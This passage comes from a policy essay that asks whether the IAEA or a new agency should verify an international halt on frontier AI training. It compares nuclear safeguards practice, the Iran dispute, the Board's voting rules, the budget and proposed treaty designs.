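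A desk-based mapping like Krawec's can separate the nuclear tools that depend on radioactivity from those that don't, and can identify the institutions that an AI version would need. But only trials in working data centres, with a team trying to cheat, can show how often an inventory would catch a missing chip, how much the inspections would cost and how well they would work against an operator determined to deceive. Krawec herself recommends building a trial database and studying how well data centres can be assessed using satellites and thermal images.

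Comparing nuclear and AI inspection tools one by one can also hide a difference in how the tools work together. IAEA analysts use the inventory listing to calculate the material balance, which is where they detect a loss. AI inspectors could likewise use a hardware inventory to calculate a balance of chips, but it would contribute much less to a balance of computation, which is where the violation would appear.

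### The skills the IAEA has and those it would have to hire

The IAEA's present staff could do roughly half of a halt agency's work, and could start on it with fairly little retraining.

| Skill | Use at the IAEA now | Use under a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory audit | Comparing declared and measured nuclear material | Comparing the chip register with server racks and sales records |
| Seals and cameras | Preserving earlier measurements between visits | Detecting the removal or replacement of chips |
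| Satellite imagery | Looking for undeclared nuclear sites | Looking for large undeclared data centres |
| State-level analysis | Combining all the evidence about a country's nuclear programme | Combining chip imports, electricity use, inspections and tips |
| Chip engineering | Little need in safeguards | Recognizing fake, altered or disabled chips |
| Workload analysis | Little need in safeguards | Telling training from inference, and one long run from many short ones |
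| Machine learning | Sorting images and documents | Reading training code and recognizing new methods |
| Cybersecurity | Protecting safeguards data and nuclear facilities | Finding out whether an operator has falsified monitoring data |

State-level analysis may be the IAEA's most valuable existing skill, and the one a new agency would take longest to build. An analyst who has spent years judging whether a country's imports fit its declared reactors could learn to do the same with chip purchases and declared data centres. Satellite analysts would need only modest retraining to recognise data centres, though their methods would be little use for detecting small clusters.

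The IAEA has some expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity, but it applies that expertise to nuclear work. In January 2025 its safeguards department invited 30 outside AI specialists to a three-day workshop in Vienna. According to the IAEA's summary, they discussed using AI to review surveillance footage, search documents, analyse satellite images and predict when cameras would fail. They advised the department to prefer small, simple models for well-defined tasks and to keep people in charge of its conclusions. The summary also mentions limits on the department's computing infrastructure and resources. The AI dangers the participants considered were disinformation, cyberattacks and the use of AI to produce nuclear material. The summary does not mention inspecting a data centre or working out what a developer has trained. Somebody who can train a program to notice movement in a storage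 hall has a useful start, but would need to learn much more to read a leading company's training code and spot an unfamiliar algorithm.

Most of the missing specialists work at the companies and laboratories that a halt would restrict. Scher and colleagues expect that their treaty could leave some AI researchers unemployed, and they cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. A halt agency could hire these researchers as inspectors if each side was willing to let the other's former AI developers read its code. An expanded IAEA and a dedicated agency would recruit from the same few thousand people, and the IAEA's head start would be in the half of the work that doesn't require AI specialists.

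## Which IAEA inspection practices could be carried over

Inspections depend on how inspectors behave as well as on their skills. IAEA inspectors visit on a schedule, keep what they see confidential and put their questions in writing. Admirers call this the agency's inspection culture. It would matter in a data centre too, because a government that takes inspectors for spies will obstruct them however good their instruments are. The phrase is vague, but most of this culture consists of six practices, and nearly all of them would work without nuclear material.

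### Six practices, moved to a data centre

Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says staff may not "seek or receive instructions from any source external to the Agency". Member states promise not to influence them. An American inspector, for example, may not take orders from the US government. A halt agency could adopt the same rule, but it would be harder to uphold there, since many of the AI inspectors would have old colleagues, and perhaps shares, at the companies they inspected. The rule already covers instructions from a former employer, but a halt agency would also need rules on shareholdings and on how soon an inspector may return to the industry.

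A state can still influence an inspection by limiting who carries it out. The agency designates inspectors after consulting the state, and Iran had barred uranium-enrichment experts from the inspection team by September 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi*. The same tactic would do more damage under a halt, because if a state rejected everyone who could read training code, the remaining inspectors could do little more than count server racks.

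Article VII.F also forbids staff from disclosing industrial secrets they learn on duty. A halt treaty could copy this rule verbatim, but companies would find it harder to trust, because an inspector could memorize a better way to train a model and no search at the exit would detect it. The agency could reduce the risk by never sending an inspector who has read one company's code to a competitor.

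Another way to protect secrets is to show inspectors less. The Additional Protocol provides for managed access, which lets a state restrict what inspectors see at a sensitive site if they can still get credible assurance that it hides no undeclared nuclear activity. Staff might cover a machine or lead inspectors along a fixed route. The most useful precedent is an earlier agreement, reached in the early 1980s between the IAEA and the countries with gas-centrifuge technology. It let inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at short notice and look for signs that the plant was making bomb-grade uranium, without learning how the centrifuges worked. Like a data centre, and unlike a reactor, an enrichment plant can use the same machines for permitted or forbidden work.

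Negotiators would have to be careful which version they copied. The managed-access rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention let a state log off its computers before inspectors come in. This protects a company's records at a chemical plant, but in a data centre it would hide the evidence inspectors need. The IAEA's escort rule has a similar weakness. State officials may accompany inspectors as long as they do not delay them. An hour's delay seldom matters much with sealed plutonium, but an AI developer could use it to stop a training run and delete the files.

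Routine presence means that inspectors come so regularly that a visit doesn't imply suspicion. A halt agency could easily adopt this practice, but it would need to check more often than the IAEA does. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to check bomb-usable material about once a month, because a state might need only weeks to make a weapon from it. At the biggest data centres, a forbidden computing run might take only hours, so the agency would need staff living nearby and instruments that record continuously.

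Inspectors also want to see a plant's design before it operates, and the Statute lets the agency examine the plans to check that the finished building will allow effective safeguards. For a data centre, the plans would cover the power supply, cooling, network cables and doors wide enough for a server rack. The agency could ask the builder to route all outside traffic through one monitored room, which costs far less at the design stage than after construction. Design review does not depend on nuclear material, but it would come too late for existing data centres.

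Iran's newest enrichment plant shows what inspectors lose without this information. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, but military strikes prevented the visit. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). In a confidential report in November 2026, the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

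The last practice is a written procedure for disputed findings. Inspectors report a suspected violation to the Director General, who passes it to the Board for the steps set out in Article XII.C. The accused state can answer on the record. In September 2026, Iran's ambassador referred the Board to his government's objections, which the agency had circulated as an official document (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*).

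If the electricity meter at a data centre showed forty hours of full load that the operator's log did not explain, the IAEA's procedure of a written question, a written reply and a board that reads both would work, but it would have to be much faster. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, over failures to cooperate dating back to 2019, and reported it to the Security Council in September 2026. In the fifteen months between the finding and the report, 100 unregistered H100s could have finished three training runs at the draft treaty's limit for new models. A halt agency would need deadlines of days, and the power to have the chips switched off while the dispute continued.

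### What inspectors missed in Iraq and North Korea

The IAEA did not start with all of these practices. It added several of the most important after two failures in the early 1990s.

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and raised no alarm. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site and at places Iraq had never declared. The IAEA uncovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave inspectors rights that no ordinary safeguards agreement contained. That June, guards kept an inspection team out of a military site near Fallujah. The team photographed a convoy of trucks carrying enrichment equipment away, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning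 shots.

Inspectors had mostly measured the declared material correctly, so better measurement would not have exposed the programme earlier. The agreement, as the agency then applied it, gave them little reason and few means to enter the building next door.

North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium, about 90 grams, on a single occasion. The IAEA analysed samples from the plant, and the isotopes indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. Satellite images suggested that two undeclared sites held waste from the process. North Korea said they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear work. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection, using its existing power to look beyond declared sites when routine inspections leave questions open. North Korea refused and, a month later, announced that it would leave the NPT.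 The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

States responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997. According to *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards to Prevent Clandestine Nuclear Weaponization* (Thomas and White, 2026), a briefing for a student Model UN, a state that signs the protocol declares its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from mining to waste, along with equipment production, imports, exports, research and future plans. Inspectors can also ask to see any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already there for an inspection. At Tuwaitha, inspectors could have reached the other buildings on two hours' notice. Thomas and White credit the protocol with helping to reveal undeclared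 activities in Egypt, South Korea and Iran.

Under a halt, the equivalent of Tuwaitha would be a campus with one hall of declared chips running models for customers and another hall, behind a different fence, where a forbidden model is being trained. Inspectors who could visit only the declared chips would find them all there and miss the second hall. The treaty would have to let inspectors into any building on the campus within hours, and make states declare chip-making equipment, network hardware and construction plans as well as the chips. These rules would have to apply in every country from the first day. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and by Thomas and White's figures, 143 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had brought it into force by 2025, leaving about a quarter without it.

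The IAEA's history is less encouraging about how an agency would first learn of a hidden site. Plutonium chemistry exposed North Korea, but a trained model leaves no comparable evidence. Iranian whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret programme, as Wasil recounts, and inspectors then confirmed it. A halt agency would probably depend on informants even more than the IAEA does. It would need to give engineers a safe way to contact it and somewhere to live afterwards.

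### Iran since June 2025

Iran shows how much of the system depends on the consent of the inspected state. On 12 June 2025 the Board found the country in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Inspections stopped completely, and Grossi told the Board that September that the suspension had been "inevitable" (IAEA, 2025).

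The IAEA estimates that before the strikes Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran knows how much survives, although the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site.

For a few months cooperation seemed to be recovering. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities but none of those the strikes had hit, as Grossi reported in a second IAEA statement (2025). War broke out again on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

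By June 2026, the IAEA had been unable to check Iran's enriched uranium for a year. Its Board stated in a resolution of 10 June, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted nothing to weapons. Grossi said that month that a deal between Washington and Tehran required access for inspectors, but Tehran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. Iran did not let inspectors into any nuclear facility in the next reporting period, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026).

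The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, for the first time in twenty years. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any measure. Iran's ambassador had told the Board that the attacks made safe access "materially impossible". Western governments disputed this in November, citing Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remained.

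By then inspectors had returned only to the undamaged Bushehr power station, the one site they visited that quarter. The same governments said that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Grossi was asking for "incremental steps" towards a return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). On 29 November, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said the IAEA could not demand to inspect the attacked sites until it condemned the attacks (Republic World, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). At the start of December 2026 the uranium was still unaccounted for. That is a failure of verification and does not prove that Iran diverted anything, a distinction Libnanews also makes.

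A halt agency would find it harder to recover from such a gap. If IAEA inspectors get back to Isfahan, they can weigh the uranium they find and search for the rest. A halt agency's inspectors could not reconstruct eighteen months of computing in a data centre they had been unable to enter, unless a recorder they trusted had kept running throughout. The draft treaty's fallback is to switch the chips off, but without access inspectors could not confirm that the chips had stayed off.

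Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board's finding. Whether or not the finding influenced the timing, governments required to give an international agency a map of their most valuable data centres may also worry that someone else could use it to plan an attack.

### Detection without enforcement

Before the strikes, Wasil had examined the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and concluded that both supply valuable evidence but neither can make a state do anything. The OPCW can launch a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of notification, a stronger right on paper than the IAEA had in North Korea. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the treaty, but Russia protected Syria from stricter measures in the Security Council. When the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical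 weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW did not open an official investigation.

In his account, enforcement worked on Iran for a time. Sanctions led Iran to negotiate, and it accepted extensive inspections under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agreement later lost much of its force because the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, a decision inspectors could not have prevented.

This is especially serious for a halt, because the United States and China both have a veto in the Security Council. Wasil does not expect anyone to comply consistently, and so argues that AI agreements should aim to gain time for safety research, perhaps ten, thirty or fifty years, rather than delay advanced AI permanently. That aim is sensible for a treaty that can survive an occasional violation, but a halt might not survive a violation that produced a superintelligence.

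In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written while Iran was being bombed, Brundage (2025) reached a similar conclusion. A former policy adviser at OpenAI, he likes the idea of an IAEA for AI and thinks it needs access to the supply chain and the largest data centres, as well as a reputation for caring only about the facts. Inspectors would check that chips were not disappearing and that nobody was carrying models out on thumb drives. Like Belfield, he is encouraged by how few suppliers there are, since TSMC dominates advanced chip manufacturing and ASML dominates the machines for it. But war broke out in Iran even though, he writes, the IAEA largely had both access and credibility there and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions.

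He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but the American and Israeli governments still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. In AI, he expects an agency to track the ten largest data centres easily but struggle with the top hundred. It might never learn that a company had disabled a safety feature that was slowing its research.

Brundage's most important point for a halt concerns breakout time, the time between deciding to break the rules and obtaining what they forbid. The 2015 deal kept Iran about a year from a bomb, which left time for diplomacy. Brundage thinks breakout time could be hours, minutes or even seconds for some changes to an AI system, though he says the most dangerous activities may take months. He hopes that trustworthy AI auditors will eventually help inspectors keep up. Until then, a halt would need limits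 strict enough to keep breakout time long, so that inspectors could report a violation before the training run finished.

None of this favours a new agency over the IAEA. Governments could turn its inspectors away from a site just as easily, and its reports would go to the same governments. The treaty could do more than either agency by setting penalties in advance, such as an automatic end to chip deliveries, that no government could veto.

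### The IAEA's head start

The best argument for using the IAEA itself is that it could start sooner. Suppose the United States and China signed a halt next month, after an accident that frightened both of them. The IAEA already has inspectors who have been refused entry to sites. It also has cameras, seals and laboratories, settled arrangements for visas and immunity, and inspection agreements with nearly every state, and legislators have heard of it. A dedicated agency would start with little more than a treaty, and would have to find offices and hire staff in the first weeks, when it needed to be inspecting. Its inspectors would also need time to gain experience, because they learn to tell whether an odd answer is evasive or merely bureaucratic only by seeing many cases.

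How much of this belongs to the IAEA depends on where the practices are recorded. Negotiators could quickly copy published texts such as Article VII.F or the model Additional Protocol, including the amendments prompted by Iraq and North Korea, and so avoid repeating the early mistakes. The agency's internal manuals are less accessible, but its members could agree to share them.

Other practices are habits that inspectors carry with them, and a new agency could acquire these by hiring former IAEA inspectors. There is a steady supply of them because the IAEA normally limits professional staff to about seven years, with exceptions. This turnover is also a reason to use the IAEA itself. If the habits survive although people keep leaving, the organization must be passing them on, presumably through training courses, supervisors and older colleagues who correct newcomers' first reports. A new agency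 that hired former inspectors would still have to build its own system for training their successors.

The IAEA's existing relationships would help less than they appear to. Its daily contacts are with nuclear regulators and atomic energy ministries. Inspecting data centres would mean dealing with trade ministries, chip manufacturers and cloud companies, which have no more history with the IAEA than with a new agency. The IAEA is well known, but Iran, Russia and China now also associate it with a dispute. In September the three governments jointly complained that its Board was "politicizing" a technical matter. That may not stop China from accepting the IAEA as a verifier, but it weakens the claim that the IAEA would start with everyone's trust.

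A new inspectorate can start work quickly. In April 1991 the Security Council gave the IAEA the nuclear inspections in Iraq and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for most of the rest. The IAEA had a team in the country by mid-May, and UNSCOM sent its first chemical-weapons inspectors less than a month later, in June.

UNSCOM staffed its inspections with experts borrowed from governments, and this later hurt the agency. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees and took a training course first. A halt agency that needed staff quickly would also be tempted to borrow them, since the quickest source of people who understand AI chips is the American and Chinese governments and their companies.

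The OPCW had more time to prepare. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and a preparatory commission in The Hague spent the following years drafting procedures and training inspectors. Inspections began within about six weeks of the treaty taking effect in April 1997. The IAEA also began with a preparatory commission. An annex to its Statute created the commission on the first day that states could sign, and let it appoint staff and borrow money from the UN before the agency legally existed.

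These cases show how soon inspectors arrived but not how good they were, and neither UNSCOM nor the OPCW had to invent methods as new as those for checking a training run. Still, the cases suggest that the IAEA's advantage depends on how states reach a halt. If they sign one in a panic, with inspections to begin at once, the IAEA could be counting chips while a new agency was still hiring. If ratification takes several years, a preparatory commission could use that time to recruit former IAEA inspectors, pair them with chip engineers and rehearse in working data centres, and the IAEA would lose most of its head start before the first inspection.

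## The IAEA's board, budget and promotion of nuclear power

The IAEA's Board of Governors, not its inspectors, would vote on whether a country had broken the halt. Governments that disliked the result could withhold money for the next inspection. The IAEA might be able to start counting chips before a new agency had hired anyone, but a state thinking of opening its data centres to it would carefully consider both the Board's role and the risk to funding.

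### Thirty-five seats

Under Article VI of the Statute, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". It also designates the most advanced member from any of eight world regions that has no country among the ten. In practice this makes 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, mostly under regional quotas, such as five seats for Latin America and one for the Far East. Elected members cannot be re-elected immediately to the same kind of seat, but designated members can return every year, so the United States, Russia and China effectively have permanent seats.

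Uranium mining counts towards a country's rank in this system, but computing does not. That makes no difference to the United States and China, which lead in both nuclear technology and computing, but it matters for the countries behind them. The Netherlands, home of the company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, normally has to win election to one of four West European seats. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of those chips, has no seat, because the IAEA recognizes Beijing as China's only representative. IAEA inspectors do visit Taiwan's nuclear sites under older agreements, and most UN bodies could not offer even that much access. Niger, an elected member with uranium mines and almost no AI industry, would have a vote on a Chinese data centre that counted as much as the United States' vote.

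The stalled amendment to enlarge the Board would not change this criterion. The Board could set up a committee on AI, as Article VI allows, and take advice from chip-making states. Governors are diplomats who already rely on the secretariat to explain uranium isotopes. They could rely on it to explain chips too, but their votes are harder to predict.

### From a vote on Iran to a vote on China

Each member of the Board has one vote, and none has a veto. A simple majority of those voting for or against decides most questions. The Board can decide, also by simple majority, that some kinds of question need a two-thirds majority.

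On 10 June 2026 the Board told Iran to account for its enriched uranium and let inspectors check it. The resolution passed by 21 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 10 abstentions, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026). In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with the same three countries against and eight abstentions, according to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Both resolutions would also have passed under a two-thirds rule, since they won 21 of the 24 votes cast in June and 23 of the 26 in September.

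Suppose inspectors find forty hours of unexplained computing at a Chinese data centre, and the governments behind the Iran resolutions (the United States, Britain, France and Germany) ask the Board to find China in non-compliance. If every member repeated its June vote, the finding would pass easily. To stop it, China would need at least a tie. It would have to persuade nine of the 21 supporters to vote against the finding (12 to 12), or all ten abstainers and four supporters (17 to 17). Abstentions don't count, so if supporters would only abstain, China would need 18 of the 21 to do so.

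But members may not vote on China as they vote on Iran, which sanctions have isolated for years. China is a major trading partner of nearly every country on the Board, and some governments that freely criticize Iran would hesitate to criticize China. A case against the United States would be even harder to win. The United States wrote the Iran resolutions with three of its allies, so China and Russia would need to find a majority without them. Only one other member voted with China and Russia in defence of Iran, though some of the members that abstained might support a case against the United States.

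China would probably conclude that this Board is readier to find against it than against the United States. The United States also has reason to be cautious, because a majority of foreign governments could rule against it over its most valuable industry. The lack of a veto for either country makes the Board a better judge of them, but it also makes them less likely to accept the Board in that role. The drafters of a new treaty could choose different voting rules.

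In November, China joined Russia and Iran in a statement opposing "unconditional insistence on normal implementation of safeguards" at the bombed sites while the threat of attack remained, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. (Al-Manar belongs to Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally.) China, or any other country that believed its data centres were targets, could object to routine inspections there on the same grounds.

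### The Director General

Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has led the IAEA since December 2019. He opened the Board's November 2026 meeting, according to the Turkish site Haberler.com. He is also running to succeed Guterres as UN Secretary-General. He came second in the Security Council's ninth informal poll, with eight votes for and six against, but three of the five permanent members opposed him, according to Cyprus Mail's *Grynspan tops UN SG straw poll, two permanent members vote against* (2026). In the tenth, two other candidates tied for second behind Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, Enikos reported. The opposition matters because a halt would need several permanent members to trust whoever runs its verification. However, the ballots are secret, and the reasons for opposing him could have nothing to do with inspections.

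Grossi has readily offered the agency's services for nuclear agreements. In June 2026, he told the Board he was ready to verify any settlement over Iran, and said there was a "universal expectation" that the IAEA would do so (IAEA, 2026). In his best-known remarks on AI, from December 2025, he described it as a source of demand for nuclear electricity and a tool to help inspectors sort through camera footage. Even if he offered to inspect data centres, the offer would not commit anyone, because the Statute puts the Director General under the Board's control.

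### A budget that does not grow

Members must pay for the IAEA's regular budget, which is €442.1 million for 2026, the same as in 2025. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the original proposal would have kept pace with prices. Members settled on zero nominal growth instead, which removed €51 million over two years. Apart from €6 million for capital investment, the money for 2026 goes to six programmes:

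| Programme | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification | 171.4 | 39% |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 22% |
| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 48.5 | 11% |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | 11% |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 10% |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 7% |

The draft update for 2027 again held the total flat. At the agency's inflation adjustment of 3.8% a year, that would leave the budget worth about 7% less than in 2025. In *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU said it would support the draft but warned that such budgets "will not be sustainable over time". It also expected safeguards to need more money because the amount of nuclear material under inspection keeps growing.

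Many members also pay late. In May 2026 they still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the previous year's bill, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). By June more than half had not paid that year's contributions, and Grossi warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) adds that the late payers included members with the largest bills, without naming them. (The agency was still inspecting in November, so it evidently found enough to continue.)

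The United States and China are charged the two largest contributions. Under the Statute, a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two full years of contributions, so either country could withhold funds from an investigation of its own data centres for a long time and still vote on the outcome. A whole training run might go undetected during even a short gap in monitoring those centres.

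Inspecting data centres would also take far more staff time. Grossi told the Security Council in October that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field last year at more than 1,400 sites, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. That is about ten days per site. Keeping one inspector at a data centre around the clock would take three eight-hour shifts a day, or 1,095 a year, so the IAEA's entire field effort would cover only twelve data centres. Covering the hundred largest, which Brundage expected an agency to struggle with, would take nearly eight times that effort. Cameras and instruments could replace many of the shifts, but nobody has yet established what a reliable set would cost.

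The world could easily afford this. Grossi has said that spending on data centres could reach $7 trillion by 2030. A new agency would have to ask the same rich countries for money, with the same risk that they pay late. The IAEA already calculates the safeguards part of each member's bill separately (€172.4 million for 2026, according to the IAEA's *Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget for 2026*), so it could add a separate AI part and charge it only to the parties to the halt.

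### The quarrel over technical cooperation

Through technical cooperation, the IAEA helps member states in areas such as cancer treatment, crops and water. In its July 2026 statement, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna complained that safeguards take most of the regular budget and leave this help dependent on voluntary contributions.

The first half of the complaint is wrong, because the share is 39%. The second half is largely right. The regular budget pays the staff who manage technical cooperation, but the projects depend mainly on a fund to which members are asked, but not obliged, to contribute. The programme's expected €129.1 million and the three promotional lines of the budget total about €256 million for 2026. That is well above the budget for verification, though safeguards also receive some voluntary money. Promotion is therefore not short of money compared with safeguards, but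 its funding is less secure.

Many governments share this concern, though they are less hostile to the agency than Iran's. The Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that speaks jointly with China, wants the budget to reflect the equal importance of promotion, safety and safeguards. Voluntary contributions made up 34.7% of the IAEA's revenue in 2025, and the group warns that relying on them too heavily could damage the agency's independence. It would have the same objection if the United States offered a voluntary contribution to pay for AI inspectors, and China would have a stronger reason to agree than it does now.

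A second inspectorate would make the dispute worse. If the IAEA paid for AI verification from its regular budget, and this cost more than about €93 million a year, inspection would take more than half of the budget and Iran's complaint would become true. The Group of 77 could then ask for a matching increase in promotion. Its members hold more than a third of the votes in the General Conference, which is enough to block a budget. They also want a say in how the agency uses AI for its own work, so they would probably not let it take on an AI inspectorate without long negotiations.

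### Promoter and inspector

The IAEA's missions of promoting and controlling nuclear technology were part of one bargain from the start. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, ask what AI governance can learn from this combination. They cite Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, who found that states that received IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found a similar pattern in nuclear aid between governments. The aid may not have caused this, since a state that wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for reactors. But a halt agency that rewarded compliance with chips and training would run the same risk, because a country could later use both to break the halt.

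The IAEA also has a more specific conflict of interest, because it promotes nuclear power to AI companies whose compliance it would have to verify. In December 2025 it held its first symposium on AI and nuclear energy in Vienna. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 252 organizations registered, including 13 AI and technology companies, and Google and Oracle took part. Grossi told them that only nuclear energy could meet the needs of AI data centres. He called the relationship a "structural alliance", under the name "Atoms for Algorithms", which recalls Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. A Google manager described nuclear energy as an "essential, non-negotiable component" of the industry's fuel mix (Balkan Green Energy News, *IAEA hosts landmark symposium*, 2025).

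Microsoft already has a twenty-year contract for power from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Google has agreed to buy electricity from several small reactors that could be running by 2030, according to UN News' *Will AI kickstart a new age of nuclear power?*. Grossi recommends small reactors for data centres partly because the owner can add more of them as "an AI cluster expands". Under a halt, the agency would also have AI inspectors whose job was to stop some of those clusters from expanding.

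Suppose IAEA experts help a country plan two reactors for a new data-centre campus, and five years later IAEA inspectors find a forbidden training run there. The halt treaty requires the operator to switch off the chips, so the reactors would lose their main customer and a showpiece of the agency's campaign would become an embarrassment. The inspectors may well report the run anyway. But if they declare the campus compliant, a rival government can claim that they were protecting the reactors.

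The IAEA sells neither reactors nor electricity, so it would not lose money if a data centre closed. A halt would also let companies keep running existing AI, which uses a great deal of power. Its conflict of interest is therefore milder than that of a regulator funded by fees from the companies it inspects.

Defenders of the agency can also point out that different people handle verification and promotion. The safeguards department has its own head, named as Massimo Aparo in Nuclear Engineering International's account of the 2024 results, and verification and nuclear power have separate budgets. Promoting reactors has not stopped inspectors from reporting on Iran's. However, Grossi is responsible for both departments, and the Board supervises both. The United States found a similar arrangement unsatisfactory and in the 1970s split its Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and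 regulated nuclear power, into separate bodies.

Nuclear inspectors mostly check whether any material is missing, and a reactor can keep running while people dispute their findings. AI inspectors might have to shut down computers that reactors were built to power. A bias in favour of nuclear power's customers would therefore do more harm in AI verification than it does in nuclear safeguards.

A dedicated agency could avoid the link with nuclear power, but it might still need to offer its members some benefit. Twenty countries joined the IAEA in the past decade, by its own count, and many developing countries value its help with medicine and farming more than its inspections. That help gives them a reason to stay in an organization that also inspects them. A halt agency that only administered prohibitions could find it hard to attract countries with no advanced AI or chips to give up.

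### If a dispute over AI spreads

If one organization ran both inspectorates, a dispute over chips could damage nuclear inspections. A state that the IAEA accused of hiding a training run could delay visas for nuclear inspectors, withhold its dues or threaten to leave. Iran's case is a warning, although its dispute is entirely nuclear. After attacks on some of its facilities, Iran closed nearly all of them to inspectors, including many that had not been bombed.

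Members have also punished the agency over matters unrelated to inspections on their own territory. In 1982, a year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The United States walked out, suspended its participation and withheld its contributions for several months. An adverse finding about an American data centre would affect the United States much more directly.

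Nuclear disputes could also damage AI verification. If Russia and China stopped cooperating with the IAEA over Iran, AI inspectors might lose access to Chinese data centres for reasons unrelated to AI. Nuclear safeguards have survived long disputes with Iran and North Korea, though with some damage, but a halt on superintelligence might not survive if inspectors were unable to monitor China for a year.

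Supporters of a combined agency expect that linking AI and nuclear inspection would discourage governments from rejecting either. A government that left the IAEA to escape AI inspection would also lose its vote on nuclear questions and the agency's help with hospitals and reactor safety. One that depended on imported chips would be more reluctant to turn nuclear inspectors away. The IAEA has 181 members, so it could offer this arrangement to almost every country from the first day, while a new agency might begin with a few dozen.

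This argument works best for countries that need what the agency provides. Those benefits could keep Kenya or Kazakhstan in both systems. The United States and China can treat their own cancer patients and build their own reactors, so they would have much less to lose by leaving. Negotiators should probably include a clause in a halt treaty stating that no dispute over AI affects a country's nuclear obligations. But a government can retaliate without breaking any obligation, for instance by taking the longest time the rules allow to approve an inspector.

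## Proposed designs for a new halt agency

The founders of a dedicated agency could decide from the start who votes, who pays and what inspectors may do. Several groups have proposed designs that cover these questions. The two most detailed drafts, both from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in autumn 2025, differ on who should be in charge.

### The International Superintelligence Agency

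*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with three organs, much like the IAEA's. The draft is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

Every party would have one vote in the Conference of the Parties, which would meet at least once a year, set policy and adopt the budget. The Conference would elect 10 of the 15 members of the Executive Council for two-year terms. The other five seats would belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General would do the daily work, with separate divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use and controlling research. All parties would contribute to the budget on a scale derived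 from the UN's.

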